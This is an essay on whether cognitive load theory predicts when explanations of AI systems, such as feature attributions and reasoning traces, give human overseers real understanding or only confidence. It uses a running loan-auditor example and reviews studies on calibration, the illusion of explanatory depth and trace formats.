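# Does cognitive load theory predict when AI explanations produce understanding and when they only produce confidence?

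## Cognitive load theory and why it is applied to AI explanations

Cognitive load theory is a theory of teaching. People can think about only a little new material at a time, and the theory's main claim is that they learn more when a lesson does not waste that capacity. John Sweller, an educational psychologist at the University of New South Wales, developed the theory in the 1980s, and it has since become one of the most popular in his field. More recently, some researchers who design explanations of AI systems have borrowed it. They hope that explanations which are easier to process will help the people who oversee AI understand what a system does.

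An auditor checking a bank's loan model might read an explanation of why it refused an applicant. If the explanation works, she can then predict how the model will treat similar applicants, and she has some chance of noticing if the model's reasons are bad. She might instead feel that the refusal makes sense without being able to do either. Cognitive load theory would be valuable for oversight if it could predict which will happen. But Sweller developed it for classrooms, where the material is usually true and a test at the end shows who has learned it.

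### Sweller's number puzzles

Sweller's (2016) *Story of a Research Program* traces the theory to an experiment he ran with two research students, Bob Mawer and Wally Howe. Undergraduates had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. To get from 15 to 16, for instance, they would multiply to get 45 and then subtract to get 16. Harder puzzles needed the same pair of moves several times, and Sweller had picked the numbers so that only strict alternation would work. The students solved nearly all of the puzzles, but very few noticed that the answer was always to alternate, a rule Sweller could have explained in one sentence.

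Sweller attributed this to a shortage of mental capacity. People who face a puzzle of this sort tend to compare where they are with where they want to be, then search for a move that narrows the gap, a strategy psychologists call means-ends analysis. The students had to keep the current number, the target, the difference and the possible moves in mind at once, which left them no capacity for noticing a pattern. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), the first full statement of the theory, Sweller argued that ordinary problem solving takes up the capacity that learning needs. He and the psychologist Marvin Levine had already tried removing the target. Students with no specific goal applied substantially more of what they had learned to new problems.

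Participants in these experiments succeeded at tasks without learning from them, and the same could happen in oversight. An auditor might make sound decisions about dozens of loan files with an explanation on the screen and still not know the rule behind the model's scores.

### Working memory, schemas and the three loads

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and combines new information for a few seconds. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, and people organise what they keep there into schemas, which each combine many elements. A schema brought back into working memory counts as a single item, however much it contains. In *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) base their model of expertise on chess research that traced players' skill to their memory of board positions and the best moves for each. They therefore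 regard adding knowledge to long-term memory as the main job of teaching.

The load that material places on working memory depends on its element interactivity, which is the number of pieces of information a person must hold in mind together because each depends on the others. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) show how to count these elements in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*. Someone learning that Na stands for sodium does not need to think about chlorine, so a long list of chemical symbols is hard to learn but involves only one element at a time. By contrast, a beginner solving a/b = c for a has to relate every symbol and every step to the others, which the paper counts as 28 elements. For a person who already knows the procedure, the count is 1.

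Researchers divide the demand on working memory into three loads. Intrinsic load depends on the material and on what the person already knows. For the auditor, these are the loan model's actual rule and her experience with such rules. Extraneous load is what the presentation adds, for example when the key to a chart is on a different page. Germane load is the working memory a person devotes to building schemas, though the theory's founders have changed its definition and other researchers dispute it. A designer can lower intrinsic load only by changing the material or the reader's knowledge, so most of the theory's practical advice concerns extraneous load.

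### What the auditor reads

An explanation of an AI system can be anything that conveys to a person how the system works inside or why it gave an output. The auditor may meet several kinds:

- **Feature attributions** list the inputs and give each a number for how much it counted towards the refusal. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods for producing them.
- **Counterfactuals** describe a change that would have altered the output: with debts under £10,000, the applicant would have got the loan.
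- **Reasoning traces** are the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. If the bank uses a language model to assess applications, the auditor can read the trace for this one.
- **Displays of internal features** show patterns of activity inside the model that tend to go with a recognisable concept, such as unstable employment, and mark which of them were active for this applicant.

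Cau and Spano (2025) point out in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* that experiments have mostly studied feature attributions. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) also distinguish local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. The auditor is reading a local explanation of one refusal, but the bank wants her opinion of the whole model.

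### Counting the elements in a refusal

Suppose every applicant starts with 100 points and needs 60 for approval. This applicant has 52, and the auditor sees a feature attribution that accounts for the 48 points the applicant lost.

| Feature of the application | Points |
|---|---|
| Income of £24,000 | −7 |
| Debts of £18,000 | −7 |
| Eight months in current job | −7 |
| Two missed payments | −17 |
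| Size of the loan | −10 |

In the simplest case, each feature affects the score separately. Debts of £18,000 lower the score by 7 points whatever the applicant earns. The auditor can look at the debt and its deduction, decide whether the deduction seems reasonable, add it to a running total and move on. She holds three elements in mind at a time. A chart with twenty rows would take her longer, but she would still need to hold only three at a time.

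Suppose that three of the features interact. Income, debts and time in the job don't lower the score individually, but an applicant who earns under £30,000, owes more than £10,000 and has been in the job for less than a year loses 21 points. To understand that penalty, the auditor needs to keep nine elements in mind: three facts about the applicant, three limits, the condition that all three must hold, the size of the penalty and her running total. She can't put any of them aside, because she can't tell whether the debts matter until she has checked income and time in the job. Someone with long experience of consumer lending might recognise the combination as one familiar kind of risky borrower and need to keep only about three elements in mind.

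These counts are rough, and someone else might reach six by treating each fact and its limit as one element. Chen and colleagues say that all such counts are estimates because they depend on a guess about what the reader already knows, and they advise researchers to rely only on very large differences. They also note that most of the worked examples come from well-structured subjects such as mathematics. A ten-page reasoning trace is much less like that material than a scoring rule is, and it is less obvious what to count in it.

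There is independent evidence that statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others, are hard to follow. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his team asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The loan rule with three conditions is a three-way interaction, so adding a condition would put the auditor in the range where Halford's participants did markedly worse. When the University of Queensland (2005) announced the result, it warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and make the wrong decision.

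The chart above makes that fallback easy because it fits both models. SHAP divides a joint effect among the features that produce it. If the applicant is compared with one who has none of these weaknesses, each of the three interacting features receives a third of the 21-point penalty, and the auditor sees three rows of −7, just as she would if the features acted separately. The models differ in what happens if the applicant pays off the debts. Under the separate rule, the score rises to 59 and the applicant is still refused, but under the interacting rule, the whole penalty disappears, the score rises to 73 and the applicant gets the loan.

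### Who the overseers are, and who takes part in the experiments

An overseer is a person who must judge, audit or correct an AI system. Examples include model auditors, reviewers who read reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour, and clinicians who decide whether to follow an AI system's advice. European law now requires human oversight of some systems, yet there is surprisingly little research on how overseers cope with explanations.

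Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a decade of literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) tested an explanation on people. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed papers that mention participants only in the body, but even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to just 7%. Many of the 128 studies used college students, and some used two or three experts. Many also did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable, which measures how well people think they understand, not whether they do.

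Nearly half of the empirical studies surveyed in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) recruited non-experts through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. By contrast, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 75 studies whose participants mainly had medical training. Yet only 9 of the 116 groups of participants in that review were known to have knowledge of both medicine and machine learning. The true number may be higher, because most of the studies never assessed their participants' knowledge of machine learning. Few participants in these experiments resemble a bank's model auditor, who should know something about both lending and models.

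This is probably one reason the results are inconsistent. Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed 37 user studies and found that explanations raised users' confidence in some systems and increased their doubts in another. They name insufficient testing with the intended users as one of the field's main problems.

### The case for borrowing the theory

People who work with explanations complain of overload. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), one practitioner describes getting "30 plots slapped down" and ending up "overwhelmed and angry at the AI". The paper makes "cognitive load management" a requirement for explanatory systems.

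In *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability, Transparency, Interpretability*, Fox and Fortes Rey (2024) argue more broadly that researchers on explainable AI have given little thought to the mental effort an explanation requires of its reader. They point out that an extensive survey of interpretability methods contains neither "cognition" nor "cognitive". Machine-learning explanations have many interacting parts, and their formats can make those parts harder to put together. Cognitive load theory deals with both properties, so it could fill the gap.

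Fox and Fortes Rey's main example is Algebraic Machine Learning, which they chose because it ought to be easy to explain. It has only three layers, and people can trace its rules back to policies that humans wrote. They look at a model that detects signs of depression from the way a person walks. Its middle layer consists of "atoms", each of which is a small set of conditions on features such as walking speed or head posture. A reader can follow one atom with some effort, but a diagram of fewer than thirty is already hard to follow, and a finished model can have thousands. Nobody can take in a model of that size, even though its designers have hidden nothing. Condensing the model into a decision tree, a branching chart of yes-or-no questions, reduces the number of elements. Even so, to understand one node of their tree, the reader must weigh three conditions on two body measurements, with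 an "or" between them.

Fox and Fortes Rey also think that some overloaded readers give up, while others attend to whatever matches their existing beliefs and ignore the rest. An overloaded auditor might assume that the loan model treats debt as a sensible banker would, and interpret the chart to fit that assumption. Fox and Fortes Rey report that working memory may hold as few as two or three new interacting elements. By that figure, the separate loan rule just fits, but the interacting rule is far too big for a newcomer.

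They then compare the explanation methods SHAP, LIME and the less familiar Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which rates how much a feature matters given the values of the others. After inspecting sample displays, they judge that SHAP makes readers divide their attention among an image, two diagrams and a wide scale, that LIME repeats information, and that CIU has less of both problems. According to the theory, CIU should therefore work best. Their evidence is an earlier user study by other researchers, who had not considered cognitive load. People with SHAP explanations took significantly longer than people with LIME explanations. People with CIU explanations answered more questions correctly and were better at telling correct explanations from incorrect ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

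This is weak support, because Fox and Fortes Rey collected no new data and drew their prediction from the theory after seeing the results. The one clear difference is in time, and people may take longer because a display is confusing or because they are reading it carefully. The paper makes it plausible that AI explanations often overload people, but it gives much less reason to think that a less demanding explanation helps them understand better.

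### The argument in six premises

The hope that easier explanations will produce better overseers rests on a chain of claims, which designers seldom write out in full:

1. Better presentation of an explanation lowers extraneous load.
2. The capacity that this frees goes into building a schema.
3. The overseer's confidence rises only as the overseer's understanding does.
4. This holds whatever the overseer already knows.
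5. A schema is what the overseer's task needs.
6. The explanation is true of the system.

If all six hold, an overseer who has read a well-presented explanation and feels confident about it understands the system in the way the job requires.

The first two claims belong to the theory itself. In the version that Sweller and colleagues now defend, reducing extraneous load lets working memory shift to the material itself, and learning follows. The theory's founders make the second claim themselves and offer classroom experiments as evidence for it. One can still doubt it, since an auditor with forty files left to read might use her spare capacity to finish early.

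People who apply the theory to AI tend to assume the other four. None of the three loads concerns confidence, so the third premise needs a basis outside the theory. Halford's experiment gives it some support. The University of Queensland reported that people's confidence dropped along with their performance as the interactions grew. However, those participants had only the graphs, with no explanation that might have reassured them. Cau and Spano's results fit the premise less well. They had 288 people decide on eight loan requests with various kinds of AI help. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable, yet these explanations improved the overall accuracy of their decisions. This evidence is only indirect, because deciding a loan correctly is different from understanding the model, and the participants may have improved just by following the AI more often when it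 was right.

The theory's founders would reject the fourth premise as it stands. A beginner has to process more elements than an expert reading the same page, and Chen and colleagues report that most of the theory's effects disappear or reverse when element interactivity is low, as it is for people who already know the material. Fox and Fortes Rey also accept that information that helps a novice can be redundant for an expert. An explanation that works for students or crowd workers may therefore not help a professional auditor.

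On the fifth point, Sweller's students plainly lacked a schema, since they could have solved every puzzle he gave them once they knew to alternate the two moves. The auditor's work, however, includes finding the refusal that does not fit. A schema formed from fifty ordinary refusals lets her quickly process the next one as another of the same kind, so she could miss an exception.

The sixth premise is rarely in question in a mathematics lesson, where the worked solution to a/b = c is correct and the teacher knows it. Explanations of AI systems are not guaranteed to be correct. Fox and Fortes Rey acknowledge that SHAP and LIME lose faithfulness to the original model by approximating it with a simpler one. The loan chart can therefore mislead even when every number on it is arithmetically right. An auditor who predicts a score of 59 after the applicant clears the debts has read the chart easily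 and learned a rule from it, but if the features interact, the bank's model does not follow that rule.

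## How perceived and actual understanding are measured

The auditor who predicts a score of 59 has misunderstood the bank's model, but many test questions would not reveal her mistake. She predicts the exact score for any applicant who has all three of the interacting weaknesses or none of them. Even when she gets a score wrong, she may get the decision right. An applicant whose only weaknesses are a low income and high debts scores 100 rather than the 86 she expects, but the bank would approve him with either score. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same explanation, depending on how they test its readers.

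### Tests of actual understanding

Actual understanding is how well a person does on tests of understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, calls it objective understanding. According to the survey, researchers sometimes test whether people understand the explanation itself instead of the model it explains. The auditor would pass such a test because she reads her chart correctly.

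One common test is forward simulation, in which people predict what the system will do with a new case. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations to predict an AI's decisions in 20 cases without seeing the decisions themselves. An explanation can still reveal the answer. Anyone looking at the loan chart can add up the deductions, get 48 and conclude that the bank refused the applicant, without learning how to predict the next decision. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) addressed this by showing explanations only while people were learning. They then measured how much people's predictions had improved since an earlier round without explanations.

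Researchers use "counterfactual simulation" for two different tasks. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), it means predicting the output after someone else has changed the input. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the user has to find a change that produces a different output. The auditor fails the first task when she predicts that the applicant would still be refused after clearing the debts. She could easily pass the second. If asked for one change that would get the applicant approved, she would probably choose to remove the missed payments, the largest deduction on her chart. That raises the score from 52 to 69, so she would give a correct answer despite misunderstanding the model.

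In other tests, people look for errors. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) treats finding bugs in a model's data as a use of explanations separate from forward simulation and counterfactual reasoning. Its participants practised on 15 cases, with feedback after every five, and then judged another 15 without feedback.

To find an error, a person has to know what the system should have done as well as what it did. Suppose the two missed payments belong to a previous tenant at the applicant's address. An auditor who knows the scoring rule will correctly predict the score of 52, but she won't notice the mistake unless she checks the credit file. A colleague who checks the file could catch the mistake without being able to predict anyone's score.

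Transfer tests measure whether people can use what they have learned on a new problem or without the original help. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes a version called teaching ability, in which people train with explanations and then predict the system's outputs without them. A person who predicts well with the chart on the screen may do badly without it if she was only adding up the rows. A harder transfer test would be to give the auditor a second lending model and see whether she thinks to check it for interactions.

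Some researchers use more practical tasks. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants chose the most accurate of three image classifiers, using images selected so that only someone who understood the explanations could tell which it was. Someone guessing would be right one time in three, so a single choice is weak evidence that a participant understood.

No single test measures all the abilities that make up understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* acknowledges that forward simulation measures only one of them, the ability to predict. A claim that an explanation "improved understanding" is hard to assess unless the reader knows which test the researchers used.

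### Ratings and confidence

Perceived understanding is how well a person thinks they understand, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* gives "I understand this decision algorithm" as a typical statement for people to agree or disagree with. Hase and Bansal used a seven-point scale to have people rate how well each explanation showed the system's reasons for its prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct.

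Ratings of this kind are easy to collect, and explanations often raise them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations to accompany visual displays of another AI's decisions, and the average rating of understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust also rose, and people who reported more understanding tended to report more trust. The paper warns that this correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other. If feeling that they understand a system does make people trust it more, an explanation could raise their trust without teaching them anything about the system.

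People's ratings of their own understanding may not be reliable. *Features of Explainability* (2022) cites two earlier studies in which people's ratings did not match their test results. People may also answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, an auditor who agrees that she understands the loan model might mean that she knows how to use the software.

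Researchers can instead ask people how confident they are in each answer on a test. Confidence in each answer is more specific than a general rating, and if people state it as a percentage, researchers can compare it directly with the percentage of answers that are correct.

### Two measures of calibration

The third premise is that the overseer's confidence rises only as their understanding does. To test this, researchers need to measure both on the same scale. Asking for the probability that each answer is correct works better than asking for a seven-point rating. Researchers can't subtract a test score from a rating, because nobody knows what share of the questions a person who chooses 5 expects to get right. When the only options are approval and refusal, the stated probability should never be below 50%, since a guess has an even chance of being correct.

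The simplest measure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is:

overconfidence = average confidence − average accuracy

A person can do well on this measure and still have no idea which of their answers are wrong. A second measure, often called discrimination, captures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To calculate it, pair every right answer with every wrong answer and count the pairs in which the person was more confident of the right one:

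discrimination = (pairs with more confidence in the right answer + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Discrimination can be measured as the area under the ROC curve. A value of 1 means that the person was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, and 0.5 means that their confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Someone who is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer has no overconfidence, but their discrimination is only 0.5. Someone equally accurate who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 50% in every wrong one is overconfident by 20 points but has perfect discrimination.

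Suppose the auditor uses the bank's old interface to predict the model's decisions on 100 applications and gets 60 right. She says she is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 70% sure of the other 50, of which 20 are right. The bank then introduces a new interface that is easier to read. Using it on another 100 applications, she gets 62 right and says she is 90% sure of every answer.

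| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 62% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 28 points |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Her understanding and her overconfidence have both grown. Measuring only accuracy would show a small improvement, and measuring only confidence would show a large one. Neither measure would show that she has become worse at knowing when to doubt herself. With the old interface, she could recheck the 50 answers she was less sure of and find 30 of her 40 mistakes. With the new one, she has no reason to recheck any answer before another, and 50 chosen at random would contain about 19 of her 38 mistakes.

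A real experiment could easily miss the gain in accuracy. A researcher would need about 9,300 independent answers for each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 62% at the usual threshold for significance. Detecting the ten-point rise in confidence would take fewer than 100, assuming a standard deviation of about 20 points. So when a small study finds that an explanation raised confidence but had no significant effect on accuracy, people may still have learned a little from the explanation.

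### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimate their understanding even of things much simpler than AI systems. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated 48 items. For each of four items, they wrote a step-by-step account of how it worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding again, and the ratings were lower.

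Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain how it works. They called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Later researchers calculated from two of the original studies that ratings dropped by about half a standard deviation. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People may overestimate their understanding because they notice a device's visible parts and forget about the hidden ones, or because they mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works.

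Gaviria and Corredor also tested whether mental load makes the illusion worse. They analysed data from 255 students who rated their understanding of events in their country's history. Some did so under time pressure while remembering patterns of dots and lists of syllables. The extra load had no direct effect on the illusion. Students who did worse on the memory tasks did show a larger illusion, but this comes from an exploratory analysis and may reflect differences between the students. The students were also under load while judging their knowledge, whereas cognitive load theory is mainly about load during learning.

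On the usual interpretation, people who try to explain how a zipper works discover gaps in their knowledge. When they rate their understanding again, the second rating is more accurate than the first, and the drop gives some idea of how overconfident they were. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on this interpretation in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. They had people rate their understanding of six things, explain one of them and then rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the five things that people had not explained. In the third experiment, which covered natural and economic topics as well as devices, people who had tried to explain a zipper rated their understanding of how snow forms lower than before.

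In their second and third experiments, Meyers and colleagues added a control group who typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, but by less. In the second experiment, ratings dropped by an average of 0.36 points for the thing people explained, 0.44 for the things they didn't explain and 0.19 in the control group. In the third, the average drops were 0.21, 0.42 and 0.15. The researchers caution against concluding that explaining something else works better than explaining the thing itself, because the pattern varied from item to item.

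These results make a drop in ratings much harder to interpret. Part of the drop seems to come just from answering the same question twice. Another part may be a general loss of confidence, since explaining a zipper can't reveal what someone doesn't know about snow. An auditor who lowers her rating from 5 to 4 after trying to explain the loan model might also have lowered her rating for an unrelated device, such as her coffee machine. The one-point drop therefore doesn't measure how far she had overrated her understanding of the model.

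The usual interpretation may still be partly right. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis that extends this work, compared how well people thought they understood something with how well they explained it. People with a larger gap lowered their ratings more, but only for the thing they had explained. The thesis concludes that a failed explanation exposes specific gaps and also makes people feel less knowledgeable about most other things. To separate the two effects, researchers need both people's ratings and an independent test of what they know.

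### Testing the illusion on loan predictions

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, used such a test to look for the illusion in people reading feature attributions. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the borrower's default risk. Shading based on SHAP values showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the estimate. The model used only seven features, but it combined 100 decision trees, and the features could interact. Participants could load new requests or make up one of their own and see how the estimate changed.

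The study included 40 people recruited through a university, whom a moderator guided by video call, and 107 online workers who had no moderator. After exploring the explanations, participants described in 50 to 100 words how the model worked. They then answered eight prediction questions and saw how many of their answers matched the model's. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

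| Average rating after | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Describing the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group became less confident after describing the model, and again after seeing their results. The online group's confidence hardly changed until they saw their results, when two-thirds lowered their ratings. Answering the questions did not significantly reduce confidence in either group. An auditor who makes predictions but never finds out whether they were right may therefore stay as confident as she was at the start.

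Both groups did poorly on the test. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have averaged 1.86. The online group's answers were significantly further from the model's, yet that group was more confident on average. This counts against the third premise, though the groups differed in several ways. The moderated participants spent nearly ten minutes exploring the explanations, compared with under four minutes online, and they could ask the moderator questions.

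The six participants who thought aloud gave some idea of what went wrong. All of them realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. One rule that participants formed, that self-employed people in rural areas are a high risk, left out the effect of another feature. The loan auditor makes a similar mistake when she treats the applicant's debts separately from income and time in the job. Chromik and colleagues suggest that people who know which features a model uses, and have seen their effects in a few cases, may believe they know how it reaches all its predictions.

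Chromik and colleagues conclude that their participants overestimated their understanding. The evidence for this is fairly good, but it doesn't show by how much. The researchers told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and that only a 7 meant also understanding their exact effects and possible interactions. The average rating of 4.75 was therefore a fairly modest claim. But in six of the eight questions, participants had to place the model's estimate within a range of about 20 percentage points. A person could know which features mattered most and still get several of these wrong.

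There was also no control group that rated itself repeatedly without describing the model or taking the test. Meyers's control groups lowered their ratings by 0.15 to 0.19 points, about as much as the online group did after describing the model (0.14). The moderated group's drop of 0.65 at that stage and the online group's drop of 0.99 after seeing their results are too large for repetition alone to explain.

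The study also doesn't show whether the explanations made people's predictions more accurate. The explanations raised the online group's ratings from 4.33 to 4.75, but the researchers tested predictions only afterward, so accuracy might have risen as much as confidence or not at all. To find out, they would have had to test predictions before the explanations as well, or test a separate group who never saw them.

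### The same text from a chatbot

*Overconfidence without Understanding* includes comparison groups, but it concerns explanations given by an AI, not explanations of an AI. The researchers asked 102 university students to predict how well they could explain the answers to four questions. One group first put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned answers the researchers had checked in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. The students then wrote their explanations and rated them.

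The gap between the students' predictions and their later ratings of their own work was largest in the chatbot group. The doubts that Meyers and colleagues raise would apply to that gap alone, but the researchers also had the explanations scored. Students who got the texts from the chatbot wrote less accurate explanations than students who got them directly. The result needs repeating because each group had only around 34 students.

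Both groups received the same texts, so the difference can't be due to how hard the writing was to follow. Students who asked the chatbot may have felt they understood the answers better because they got them more easily, or they may have read them less carefully. An auditor who questions a chatbot about the loan model is in a similar position, but she also has to consider whether its answers are true. The researchers had already checked the texts for the students.

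## Extraneous load in AI explanations

The first premise is that presenting an explanation better lowers extraneous load. Designers care about this mainly because they expect people to understand more as a result. To test either claim, researchers have to separate an explanation's presentation from its content and measure load.

### Bad presentation or a complicated model?

Extraneous load is the demand on working memory that a designer could remove without changing what the reader has to learn. *Embedded vs. Situated* (2026), a study of visual feedback for people exercising their facial muscles, lists searching for information and ignoring irrelevant information as two common sources.

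A long list of features is harder to classify as extraneous load than a chart key on the wrong page. If the bank's model uses twenty features and the auditor's chart has a row for each, the chart's length may come from bad design or from the model's own complexity.

Whether hiding rows of the chart lowers extraneous or intrinsic load depends on what the reader needs to learn. If twelve of the rows show zero for this applicant, she doesn't need them to see where he lost points, so hiding them lowers extraneous load. But the bank also wants her opinion of the whole model. For that she needs to learn about those twelve features too, so hiding them lowers intrinsic load by giving her less to learn.

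Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, propose an exact test of which details an explanation can do without. It applies to AI systems made of explicit logical rules. A simplification passes if, for every case in a chosen set,

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

Here P is the system's rules, F is the facts of one case, AS gives the system's answers, and m is the simplification, which can delete a detail or merge several into one. The left side is the result of running the full rules on the case and then simplifying the answers. The right side is the result of simplifying the rules and facts before running them. If the two sides match for every case, the simplification has lost nothing that matters.

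The choice of cases is therefore crucial. Suppose the bank refuses anyone under 21, and all fifty applicants in the auditor's sample are older. A designer can delete the age rule because the remaining rules give the right decision on all fifty files, but those rules would wrongly approve a 20-year-old with a good income. An overseer can't predict every case she will meet, and part of her job is to notice unusual ones, so she has more reason than a student to want details that make no difference in ordinary cases.

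### Effort ratings and other measures

Researchers most often measure load with a mental effort rating. After a task, people answer a single question about how hard they worked, usually on a seven- or nine-point scale. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire developed for jobs such as flying aircraft, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Studies of explanations often use only two or three of them.

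Both instruments measure overall load. If the auditor rates her effort at 6 out of 7, she may have struggled with the chart or with the rule behind it, or she may have worked hard because the case interested her. Some questionnaires have separate items for the three loads, though researchers disagree about how well people can tell the loads apart. With an overall rating, the safest way to isolate extraneous load is to show similar people the same content in two different displays and compare their ratings. Researchers seldom manage this with AI explanations, because the easier of two explanations usually leaves something out.

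Ratings can also miss load altogether. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested how well people understood computer code with and without an AI assistant. During the task, participants also had to respond to a signal, because people react more slowly when their attention is occupied. Their reactions were 11.2% slower with the assistant, but their ratings did not show the extra load. They also understood the code no better, averaging 3.22 out of 4 on a quiz compared with 3.23 without the assistant. Scores were close to the maximum, so the assistant might still help with harder code. The AI was explaining code, not its own decisions, but the result is still a reason to be careful with studies that rely on ratings alone.

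### Dividing a reasoning trace into steps

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) is one of the most direct attempts to apply the theory to reasoning traces. Schröppel argues that an ordinary trace overloads working memory because readers have to track facts, inferences and intermediate results at once. He had the language model write its trace as self-contained steps, each with a goal, the premises it relies on and a partial result, so a reader can check one step without remembering the rest. Readers can click on a statement to highlight the earlier ones it depends on. If they find a mistake, they can comment on that step, and the model rewrites the solution from there.

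Schröppel tested the format on mathematical word problems. Of the 122 people he recruited online, he excluded 25 who failed attention checks and 36 who repeatedly copied text, a possible sign of using outside tools. Of the 80 people who remained, 37 saw self-contained steps and 43 saw ordinary traces. Each person checked four solutions, two right and two wrong, and tried to correct any they thought were wrong.

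| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Share of solutions judged correctly | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| People who caught at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Share of corrections that succeeded, among those people | 0.36 | 0.60 |

People found the new format significantly easier to use and more useful, but they were no better at judging solutions, and the difference in accuracy was not significant. Neither group did well, since someone who accepted every solution would have scored 0.50. Given Schröppel's standard errors, the true effect of the new format on accuracy could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 17 percentage points to a gain of about 5, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible.

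The evidence on usefulness is weaker than it looks. Schröppel used two-sided tests for accuracy but one-sided tests for the ratings, which count only a difference in the direction he expected. I estimate that with a two-sided test, the gain in ease of use would still be just significant, but the gain in usefulness would not be.

The difference between the formats in how many people caught at least one error is more worrying. Schröppel did not test it, but if the formats were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifteen. Nearly two-thirds of the people with self-contained steps missed both wrong solutions, even though they had rated the format highly.

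Schröppel did not measure load and recommends that future studies do. Without that measurement, it is unclear which premise failed. The steps may not have lowered extraneous load, or they may have lowered it without people using the spare capacity to check the mathematics.

### Repetition as a source of load

The new traces were also about three times as long as ordinary ones, averaging 1,089 tokens (word fragments) versus 345 with the model used in the experiment. Some of the extra tokens were formatting codes, but much of the increase came from repeating context so that each step could be understood on its own.

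In cognitive load theory, the redundancy effect occurs when people learn less from material that includes unnecessary information than from the same material without it. If the arrows in a diagram already show which way blood flows through the heart, a caption describing the flow gives students more to read and another account to compare with the first. *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials* (Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues, 2021) includes removing nonessential information as one of its strategies.

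A trace for the loan model could have the same problem. Its first three steps might establish that the applicant has a low income, high debts and a new job, and the fourth might apply the 21-point penalty. If each step is self-contained, the fourth repeats all three findings. This helps an auditor who goes straight to that step, but one who has read from the beginning has to reread what they already know and perhaps check that it hasn't changed.

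A defender of the theory can say that it predicted Schröppel's result. Kalyuga (2011), in *Cognitive Load Factors Moderating the Redundancy Effect in Multimedia Learning*, advises leaving out redundant sources when people can understand each source separately. Schröppel designed his steps so that people could understand each one separately. He also suggests that the extra length may have cancelled the benefits of the structure.

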